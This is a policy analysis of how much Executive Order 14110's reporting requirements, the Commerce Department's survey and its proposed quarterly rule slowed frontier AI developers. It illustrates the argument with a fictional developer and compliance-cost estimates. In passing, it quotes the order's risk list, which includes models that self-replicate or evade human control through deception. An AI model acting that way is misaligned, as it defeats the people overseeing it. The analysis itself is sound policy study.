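# How much Executive Order 14110 slowed frontier AI developers

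## The order, and how a rule can slow a developer

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government, and it can bind private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. For this order, the administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from AI companies.

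*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, and most of them tell agencies to write guidance, carry out studies or change how they use AI themselves. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and classes it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Only a few paragraphs of section 4.2 placed binding duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Those paragraphs gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on training plans, safety tests and large computing clusters.

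The aim was to give the government advance notice of new models. Until then, only the companies knew the details of their largest projects (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and officials typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it publicly.

### Training runs, and why governments count operations

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the parameters little by little to improve the model's outputs. The longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the result in a shorter stage called post-training. Building a leading system from scratch costs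 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for "floating-point operation". The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 530,000 A100s to reach the threshold in one week, or about 44,000 to reach it in twelve. In practice it would need more, because chips in a real training run fall well short of their rated speed.

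A computing cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can train one model together. Its size is measured in operations per second, while the size of a training run is measured in total operations. The order set its threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

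Red-team tests come later, once there is a model to examine. Testers act as attackers and try to draw out dangerous abilities or expose weaknesses. They might ask the model for help making a biological weapon, or have it look for exploitable holes in software. Developers were already running such tests before the order, which matters for working out what the order added.

The worry is what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Operations can be counted earlier, because a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips will have worked out how many the run needs. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can check the figure without seeing the model's design. The count also tracks cost, which spares small firms. They estimate that computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, against $7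 million for 10^25. These estimates use a rental price they concede is optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, so governments can find and count them, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

These are the reasons for a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations, which is still in force according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing the computing done when models are in use. The White House set a higher threshold. A person who attended a briefing told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that an administration official there had said the threshold should not cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation.

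Training computation is a crude measure of risk, as its defenders acknowledge. More computation usually improves a model's accuracy in training, better accuracy usually brings more abilities, and more abilities usually bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Post-training can raise a model's abilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds used only as an "initial filter" to pick out models for a closer look. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a proxy of this kind is often more predictable for the companies it covers. A developer can at least tell beforehand whether a project will cross the threshold.

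### Two claims, and a measure for them

Two claims about the order have persisted since it was revoked. Critics said its reporting requirements were in effect a licensing system, under which an activity is illegal without government permission. Supporters of the revocation said it removed a constraint that had been slowing American AI.

Either claim could be true without the other. A permission requirement hardly slows a developer if the office grants permission the same afternoon, while a rule that requires no permission can still delay a company by months. The question of speed therefore needs its own measure. Here, "drag" means the delay or extra cost that a rule causes a developer, compared with having no such rule.

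Most of the difficulty lies in the comparison, a problem governments also face when they estimate what their own rules cost. Under the *Regulatory Burden Measurement Framework* (2026) from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials count only what a rule adds to the expenses of a normally efficient business. If airports already fence their perimeters, a law requiring fences may add no burden. Similarly, when a rule demands red-team results from a developer that already tests every model before release, only the work of writing up and submitting the results counts as drag.

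The order's length is also a poor guide to its burden. *Regulatory Compliance Burdens*, a literature review by Cordes, Dudley and Washington (2022), reports that much research on regulation uses crude proxies for cost, such as the number of pages or words in the rules. A 36-page order looks burdensome by that measure, but most of its pages contained no requirements for any developer.

### Five ways a rule can cause drag

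A rule can slow a developer in five ways, and each leaves different evidence. The examples below all involve a fictional developer named Harrow.

The simplest kind of drag is staff time. Suppose Harrow must file a report every quarter, and each report takes four employees 50 hours each. PM&C would multiply the hours by the hourly cost of the staff, the number of people and the number of filings. At $200 an hour, that comes to $160,000 a year, less than a quarter of one per cent of the $70 million that the chips for a single large run might cost. This figure could be too low, since a week of the chief security engineer's attention may be worth more in the middle of a training run than the engineer's wage suggests. To find this kind of drag, one would look for the collecting agency's estimate of hours per report, the number of companies that filed, and any sign that the paperwork delayed technical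 work.

Waiting for an official answer can slow a developer far more. Harrow sends in its test results on 1 March and may not release its model until an office replies, which happens on 1 May. Harrow needed until 15 April to finish its own preparations, so the rule delays it by 16 days rather than two months. PM&C measure delay this way, counting only the time in which a business was otherwise ready to start. The first thing to check is whether the legal text requires anything to stop until an official responds. If it does, the dates of filings and replies show how long the wait was, and finished models sitting unreleased show that it held up releases. This route bears directly on the licensing claim, because Cordes and colleagues associate delay with licences and permits, and administrative burden with reporting.

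Some rules forbid an activity outright. If Harrow intends to publish its model's parameters for anyone to download, and a new rule prohibits this for models above a certain size, Harrow loses the users it would have won. Evidence of this effect would include both a prohibition, in the text or in an official's instruction to a particular company, and some sign that the company had meant to do the forbidden thing, since a ban on something nobody planned to do slows no one. Official burden figures are little help here because PM&C excludes lost opportunities from the standard calculation unless they come from a delay, so a rule could close a whole line of business and still have a measured burden close to zero.

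A less visible possibility is that developers stay below the threshold to avoid having to report. Harrow, for example, could trim a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 0.95 × 10^26 and end up with a slightly weaker model. Two days after the signing, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that the order could create this incentive, especially if companies feared for their trade secrets.

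Economists have found similar behaviour in France, where a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a guaranteed budget, form a health and safety committee and take on other duties. An unusually large number of French firms have just under 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. In a stronger test, they found that companies usually innovate more when their export markets grow, but that firms just short of 50 employees responded much less. They estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.7 per cent.

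The equivalent for AI would be a cluster of training runs just under 10^26 operations, few just above, and a gap that closes once the duty ends. This pattern would be hard to establish because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas the French study covers a whole country's firms. Two or three runs just under the threshold could easily be chance. There are also reasons to doubt that a frontier developer would hold back. Heim and Koessler note that less computation means a less capable model if methods are held fixed, and the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year, so a company that stopped at the threshold would soon fall far behind its rivals. Similarly, the damage in the French study was confined to incremental inventions, and firms with a big advance crossed the threshold anyway. However, *Beyond Training* describes how a developer might use 10^24 operations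 of training to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10^26, by having the model compute more each time someone uses it. The better that works, the less a developer gives up by staying under a training threshold.

Finally, a rule can slow a developer by making it cautious about what rules might follow. Harrow's directors put off a data-centre contract for six months, though no rule requires them to wait, because they want to know whether developers that now have to report will later have to ask permission. Studies reviewed by Cordes and colleagues suggest that uncertainty makes firms less willing to hire and invest, and the order left future requirements uncertain. It required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a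 company reported that its model had failed a safety test.

Slowdowns caused by caution are also the hardest to prove or rule out, because a project that never started leaves few records. The best evidence would be documents from the time, such as board minutes, warnings to investors that name the order, and records of postponed chip purchases. Executives' accounts from years later are weaker evidence, since a company has reason to blame a rule for delays that had other causes. Total investment is only a rough check. A fall after October 2023 would suggest that the order had an effect, but spending can rise steeply and still be lower than it would have been without the order.

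If the order was slowing developers, its revocation would not have ended the slowdown through all five routes at once. Paperwork, waiting and bans stop mattering as soon as the duty behind them lapses. For a developer that had kept its runs small, the change would appear at its next large run, perhaps some months later. Investment that directors had held back would take longest to affect finished models, because the data centre has to be built first.

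## What the text required of developers

Section 4.2 of the order is short enough to check clause by clause for wording that makes developers wait or forbids them to do something.

The section instructs the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. A company had nothing to file until the Commerce Department asked. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the reporting duties as direct obligations on private companies, which is right in effect. The first request went out on 26 January as a mandatory survey, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024).

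### Training plans, weights and test results

Paragraph 4.2(a)(i) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, the order's name for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under the text in the Federal Register, these companies had to give the government information on three subjects "on an ongoing basis".

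The earliest duty in a model's life was to report training that was under way or planned. The report had to describe the physical and digital security around the run, particularly how the company kept sophisticated attackers from interfering with it. The text put no time limit on "planned" and did not define "demonstrating an intent" to develop a model. A company might show intent by ordering chips, hiring for a project or telling investors about its next model. The order left the Secretary to decide how firm a plan had to be before a company had to report it.

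Developers also had to report who owned the model's weights, who held them and what security measures protected them. Weights are the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model or modify it. The owner and holder can differ, for example when a developer keeps its weights in a cloud company's data centre. The text set no minimum level of security, so a developer with poor security would have complied by describing it.

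Developers also had to report how their finished models performed in red-team tests, along with anything they had done in response, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce guidance for these tests. Before that guidance existed, developers had to hand over the results of any red-team tests they had run in four areas:

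- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

The interim wording covers testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no tests had no results to send. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is looser, referring to a model's performance in "relevant" testing based on that guidance. It is most naturally read as leaving developers with a duty to report but no duty to test, because the paragraph does not require tests and section 4.1 calls only for NIST guidelines that "enable" developers to test. However, an official could have read the looser wording as assuming that every developer would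 run such tests.

### Reports on computing clusters

Paragraph 4.2(a)(ii) applied to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, including those that did not develop AI and only rented the cluster out. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' role in AI regulation, these reports would show the government the most significant computing infrastructure in the country.

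The order's paragraph on computing clusters does not require reports on who is using a cluster or for what purpose. A separate provision covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, and Biden told Congress in *House Document 118-75* (2023) that he was using a different law for that provision, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The definition and the thresholds

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has five parts:

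- It is trained on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data and needs no human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

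The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model that could help design a weapon meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse such requests.

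Developers had to report their plans, but nobody can check the last part of this definition before a model exists. That is presumably why the duty covers "potential" dual-use foundation models, and why the order adds numerical thresholds to the definition. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models and clusters covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary set these conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins.

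The text is unclear about whether a model had to meet the definition as well as cross a threshold. Morrison Foerster's likely explanation is that any model above a threshold automatically counted as a dual-use foundation model. The question hardly matters for general models, since one trained with 10^26 operations would almost certainly be large and broadly useful. It matters more for biological models. A model trained mainly on protein sequences may have only a few billion parameters and a narrow range of uses, so it could fail two parts of the definition. If biological models had to meet the definition too, their 10^23 threshold would have covered very few of them, which favours the reading that crossing the threshold was enough. BIS's later proposed reporting rule took a similar approach for general models, requiring developers to notify it of any training run above 10^26 operations.

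The order's verb tenses are also slightly mismatched. The interim threshold covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while the reporting duties begin when a company plans to train one. These provisions are consistent only if the plan alone was enough to bring a company under the duty.

For scale, Morrison Foerster cites GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold. The same amount of computation on biological data would have been about three times the biological threshold. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run at the biological threshold would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

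A cluster met the interim threshold if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Link speed matters because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results.

Even this fairly technical wording allowed two readings of the threshold, one twice as high as the other. Morrison Foerster gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second, which puts the threshold at about 50,500 chips. That speed assumes a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without sparsity, the speed halves and the threshold rises to about 101,000 chips. The order does not mention sparsity, though BIS later proposed to measure speed without it.

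A cluster below the reporting threshold for clusters could still train a model above the threshold for models, which was 10^26 operations. At half the threshold speed, and with its chips running at 40 per cent of their rated maximum, it would take 58 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* concedes that the reports would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models. An owner could also have split its chips between two data centres to stay under the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build clusters just under it, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below the limits in American export rules. But the incentive looks weak, because Nvidia was avoiding a restriction on its sales, while a cluster owner would have been avoiding a report of three facts. Only a company that strongly wanted to keep a site secret would have spent much to avoid that.

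### The power to demand reports

The order invokes the Defense Production Act without naming a provision. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, identify section 705 as the main provision. The order's phrase "information, reports, or records" follows that section's language. The Secretary of Commerce also described the demand as a survey, and the department has usually used section 705 for surveys. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already delegated the section 705 power to the department.

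Section 705 gives the President broad power to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that this includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Before using the power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The order used only part of the power, since section 4.2 calls for information but does not mention inspections or testimony.

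If a company refused to report, the government could issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, so executives would have worried more about prison or contempt.

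Section 706 of the Act also lets the President ask a court to forbid a violation or enforce compliance. This is the closest the law comes to a power to stop an activity, but the violation here would have been a failure to report, so the obvious court order would have been one to report. Neither section makes it an offence to train or release a model.

Section 705 also protects the companies that answer. If a company requests confidentiality, officials may not disclose its information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to report. Under its survey rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. These protections should have reduced companies' fear of losing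 trade secrets, though a ban on disclosure does not prevent hacking. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to store it.

The same survey rules require a company to give a complete answer by the date in BIS's letter, and a request for more time does not suspend that deadline. Extensions are generally for no more than two weeks. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering, and BIS may send back an incomplete answer. These deadlines could well have been a nuisance for the employees who had to meet them, but they apply only to the company's answers. The rules do not require a company to pause a project while BIS reads its survey.

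The order was unusual in requiring ongoing reports. According to Bullock and colleagues, earlier surveys under section 705 covered an industry at a single point in time, and BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. Developers therefore had to plan for staff to spend time on reporting repeatedly. The order did not say how often reports would be due, so nobody could have calculated the staff time needed from its text alone.

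### What the text left out

Several early descriptions made section 4.2 sound stricter than it was. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), promised that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public". *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (Axios, 2023) reported that companies would have to share their test results before releasing a model. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, referred to requirements for testing as well as reporting.

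Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 does not require developers to run tests, and it sets no standard that a model must pass. It gives officials no set period to review a report before a release, and no power to stop a training run or keep a model off the market. The order comes closest to such requirements in section 2, a statement of policy that calls for ways to test systems and reduce their risks before anyone uses them. That statement guides federal agencies and places no duty on developers.

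Heim and Koessler write in their introduction that the order requires companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their weights, but their detailed analysis later concludes that it requires neither. The order's text supports the later conclusion. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which they also describe, does require testing. Developers of models above its threshold must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

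A duty to report can still change what companies do. Heim and Koessler argue that the order strongly pushed developers to test their models and protect the weights, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the government. Testing could have added weeks of work for a developer that would otherwise have skipped it. The White House noted that 15 leading companies had already made voluntary commitments on safe and secure AI development, so the pressure probably fell mostly on other companies.

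Other parts of section 4 gave developers some reason to expect stricter rules later. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment and publication of models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The recommendations were to include requirements for safety evaluations. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public, report on models whose weights are widely available, and make regulatory recommendations. None of these provisions bound developers, but they could have slowed some by creating uncertainty about future rules.

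### One training run, from plan to release

Suppose that Harrow, the fictional developer from the previous section, decides in March 2024 to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the reporting threshold for models. It orders 102,000 H100s for a single data centre with fast links. That cluster is large enough to be reportable whether its speed is calculated with or without sparsity. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed without sparsity, training will take about 57 days.

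In March, Harrow intends to develop a potential dual-use foundation model, so it must report the planned training run and the security around it when the Commerce Department asks. Harrow can sign the contract for the chips the same day, because the order imposes no waiting period.

In August, the chips arrive and Harrow connects them into a cluster. It must report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but it can switch the machines on without waiting for a reply. If Harrow had rented the cluster, the cloud company that possessed it would have had to report it.

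Harrow trains the model in September and October. The duty to report is ongoing, so Harrow must include any changes to the run or its security in its next report. If an official thinks the security is poor, they can ask questions. Harrow has to answer them, but it can keep training while it does.

In late October, Harrow must report who owns and holds the finished model's weights and how it protects them. Section 4.2 doesn't forbid Harrow from publishing the weights for anyone to download, or require it to wait before doing so.

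In November, Harrow's red-team testers find that the model gives useful help with one step in making a biological weapon. Harrow spends three weeks training it to refuse such requests, then tests it again. The order requires Harrow to report the results and describe the fix. The three weeks count as a delay caused by the order only if Harrow would otherwise have released the model unfixed. If Harrow had not fixed the model, it would have had to report the bad result with no fix to describe, but the order would still have allowed it to release the model without waiting.

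Harrow puts the model on sale in December. It needs no certificate or reply from the Commerce Department, and it does not have to wait for officials to read its latest report.

Harrow therefore has to spend only staff time on the reports and money on any lawyers who check them. Under the text, slow government action cannot delay Harrow's schedule.

### Measures meant to speed AI up

The order also included measures intended to help AI developers, and any time or money these saved should be subtracted from a net estimate of how much it slowed them. Section 5.1 required the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visa processing for people coming to work on AI, and to clarify and modernise the immigration routes open to AI experts and startup founders. Section 5.2 gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource,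 to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. It also called for at least four new National AI Research Institutes, on top of the existing 25, and a pilot programme with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025. The visa measures were probably the most useful to frontier developers, since they recruit scarce specialists from around the world. But several of these measures only required officials to "consider" a change, so their value depended on what the agencies did. The research computing was meant for the wider research community, and would have helped frontier developers mainly by producing people they could later hire. The new institutes were due too late to count, because their deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked the order. Section 10.2 may have worked slightly against developers, because it launched a government-wide drive to hire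 AI specialists, some of whom the companies might have wanted.

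## What the Commerce Department did and what compliance cost

BIS, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the reports, sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It went to companies BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey the same day at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. According to a tracker of the order's requirements by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), she said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. She did not mention computing clusters, but the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet issued three days later, confirmed that companies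 had to report those too.

### One survey, and what companies sent back

BIS did not name the survey's recipients, and their number and the time they had to respond do not appear to be public. Stanford HAI still rated the reporting requirement "in progress" when it last updated its tracker in June 2024, partly because outsiders could not tell which companies had to comply. It also noted pushback from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

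The best clues to what BIS asked come from SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, which wrote to BIS that October requesting changes to the questionnaire. Judging by its requests, the survey asked for models' scores on a set of general benchmarks and for details of tests for dangerous capabilities. It also seems to have asked about pausing development or deployment, and about outside evaluators' role in deciding whether a model is fit to release. SIIA thought these last two subjects needed more nuance. It argued that developers will more often ask whether the right safeguards are in place than whether to pause, and that outside evaluators usually advise on risks without ruling on a release. SIIA did not suggest that BIS had told any company to stop work.

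In late October 2024 the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they had. The department did not say how many companies had reported or summarise their answers. Its confidentiality rules would have stopped it from discussing a particular company's reports, though presumably not from publishing a count.

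Raimondo's "every time" and the order's "ongoing basis" both imply repeated reports, but *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*, a legal commentary on the news site Mondaq, explains that BIS's existing rules did not provide for automatic reporting. BIS later referred to a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the press release for its proposed rule. In proposing that rule, BIS told companies that had completed the survey to report any changes since then, which suggests that it had not been collecting regular updates. The known paperwork under the order is therefore one questionnaire, plus any follow-up questions that BIS asked in private.

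The government also had earlier and closer contact with some models through voluntary agreements. The Department of Commerce reported that its AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, had signed agreements with two leading developers and finished testing one advanced model before its release. Such testing could easily take more of a developer's time than a questionnaire, but section 4.2 did not require it, so any delay to a release would have come from an agreement the developer had chosen to sign.

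### The quarterly rule BIS proposed

In a Federal Register notice of 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to turn its one-off survey into a permanent reporting system. The rule would have required anyone who crossed a threshold to report, whether or not BIS had identified them first. It would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies.

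These people and organisations would have had to email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October each year. Each notice would list any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the cluster threshold, that they planned for the following six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 if they were still incomplete. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, though it could ask for longer.

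If the rule had been in force, a bad quarter for Harrow might have gone as follows. Harrow emails its notice on 15 April. BIS sends questions on 22 April, and Harrow answers on 22 May, the last permitted day. On 29 May BIS replies that parts are missing, so Harrow resubmits on 12 June. BIS asks for clarification on 16 June, and Harrow responds on 23 June, just over three weeks before its next notice is due on 15 July. Somebody at Harrow would have been working on reports for much of the quarter, but the proposed rule did not require Harrow to delay training or a release during this exchange.

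A company with no further plans to exceed the thresholds would have had to confirm this to BIS for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting, though each confirmation could be very short. The answers to BIS's questions were harder to plan for, because the draft listed the subjects they had to address but allowed BIS to add others.

BIS kept the order's general threshold for models and left biological models to a separate survey. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Without such a rule, two developers could report operation counts for identical runs that differed by a factor of two.

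The definition of a cluster changed more. BIS proposed to raise the minimum speed of the network links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower connections. But the proposed wording also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, so the rule could have covered an owner who split chips between two sites if the connection between them was fast enough.

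BIS's explanation of its draft regulation supports the lighter reading of the order on red-team tests. The draft repeated the order's loose phrase about "relevant" tests, but when BIS explained why it needed the results, it referred to tests "that the company has conducted". It also did not propose a minimum testing programme.

BIS presented all this as a defence measure, as the Defense Production Act required. Officials needed to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and how well their owners protected them from attack. BIS wrote that the answers would help it decide whether the government should stimulate the development of these models and whether it should act to make them safer. The law firm Dorsey observed in *AI Models and Computing Clusters Reporting* (2024) that the rule would not itself restrict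 development but could lead to further regulation. A cautious board might have worried about further regulation, but the reports could also have led to government support.

### Neither proposal became a binding rule

BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the reporting rule. It accepted comments until 11 October 2024, and President Trump revoked the order 101 days later. BIS could still survey the industry under the Defense Production Act, but it no longer had an order requiring it to do so.

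Even a very fast agency could hardly have made the rule matter before the order was revoked. Comments closed only four days before the October notice date, so the only notice date left was 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation. Companies would have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so a company filing that day would not have owed detailed answers until after the revocation.

The department's other proposal concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. Raimondo had mentioned it in the same appearance at the Hoover Institution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. The department published a draft on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), the draft would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to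 verify the identity of foreign customers and report to the department any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

This draft went further than the reporting rule by allowing the Secretary to forbid cloud companies to open or keep accounts for some foreign customers, or to set conditions on those accounts. This power to stop an activity would not have applied to an American developer training its own model, because that developer was not a foreign customer. Cloud companies, some of which also train frontier models, would have had to do the compliance work and might have lost some foreign business. Developers abroad were the most likely to have had their training delayed.

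The order required the department only to propose this rule, which it did. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department does not seem to have adopted a final version before the revocation. If it did not, cloud companies never had to file the reports, and the reports cost frontier developers nothing apart from any money spent preparing for them.

### Pricing the hours

BIS estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Split among 15 companies, those hours come to about 333 each per year, or 83 a quarter. The annual total for each company is a little over eight weeks of full-time work for one employee.

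The estimate is rough. BIS did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours, or whether companies that had answered its earlier survey counted as "new" respondents. It expected at most 15 companies to report, so its total implies an average of at least 333 hours each. If only five reported, the average would be 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the business group's comment on the proposal, mistakenly treats 333 hours as the most BIS expected a company to spend.

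Industry groups thought even this estimate was much too low. The Chamber surveyed its members and concluded that BIS had understated the work. It said a report would involve the staff who run the computers and build and test the models, the business teams who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them all. SIIA also thought the reports would take considerably longer than estimated. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, from a trade group for internet and technology companies, called the estimate a vast understatement.

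These groups had an obvious interest in a high figure, and BIS had some interest in a low one because it was arguing that the extra work fitted within an existing approval for its surveys. The Chamber's list of departments is believable, and coordinating that many people can easily take longer than writing the answers. But the total should not include hours that a red team would have spent testing a model anyway.

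None of the three groups gave its own estimate, so the table shows the cost of BIS's estimate and of a burden ten times larger, at three assumed hourly rates. At $500 an hour, an employee working 2,000 hours a year would cost the company $1 million. The percentages give the cost of a year of reporting as a share of $70 million, Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single run of 10^26 operations.

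| Assumed cost per hour | 333 hours a year | 3,333 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $33,000 (0.05%) | $333,000 (0.5%) |
| $200 | $67,000 (0.1%) | $667,000 (1%) |
| $500 | $167,000 (0.2%) | $1.7 million (2.4%) |

The percentages would be smaller if measured against the full cost of a leading system, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. At $300 million, the highest figure in the table would be about 0.6 per cent. A company that trained several large models in a year would also spread the cost of one set of reports across all of them.

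More pessimistic assumptions give a higher cost. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, and BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each would spend 10,000 hours a year, enough to occupy five full-time employees. At $500 an hour, that would cost each company $5 million, a noticeable expense equal to 7 per cent of the $70 million run but less than 2 per cent of a $300 million system.

Reporting could have been inexpensive and still have delayed training. Harrow's run in the previous section, of 2 × 10^26 operations, would cost about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices and last 57 days, or almost $2.5 million a day. With staff time at $200 an hour, BIS's estimate for a year of reporting equals the cost of running Harrow's cluster for about 40 minutes, and the highest figure in the table equals about 16 hours. If the paperwork had delayed this run by a single day while the chips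 sat idle, the delay would have cost more than any annual bill in the table. Whether reporting caused delays therefore matters much more than whether BIS estimated the hours correctly.

All these figures are cost estimates for a rule that never took effect. The cost developers actually bore was from answering the January survey, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of it. If answering took as long as BIS expected a year of quarterly reports to take, each company spent about $67,000 at $200 an hour, and 15 companies together spent $1 million. If it took ten times as long, the total was $10 million. The true figure could fall outside that range, but it would have to be far above it to approach the cost of training one frontier model.

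### What commenters wanted changed

The three trade groups objected most strongly to quarterly reporting. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer BIS's questions instead of 30.

Reporting every six months would have reduced BIS's advance notice only slightly, because each notice was to cover the next six months. Annual reporting would have reduced it much more. Harrow plans its run in March and starts selling the model in December, so if it reported only each January, the government would first hear of the model after its release. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed tying the interval to the usual length of large training runs and having companies report significant surprises as they happened.

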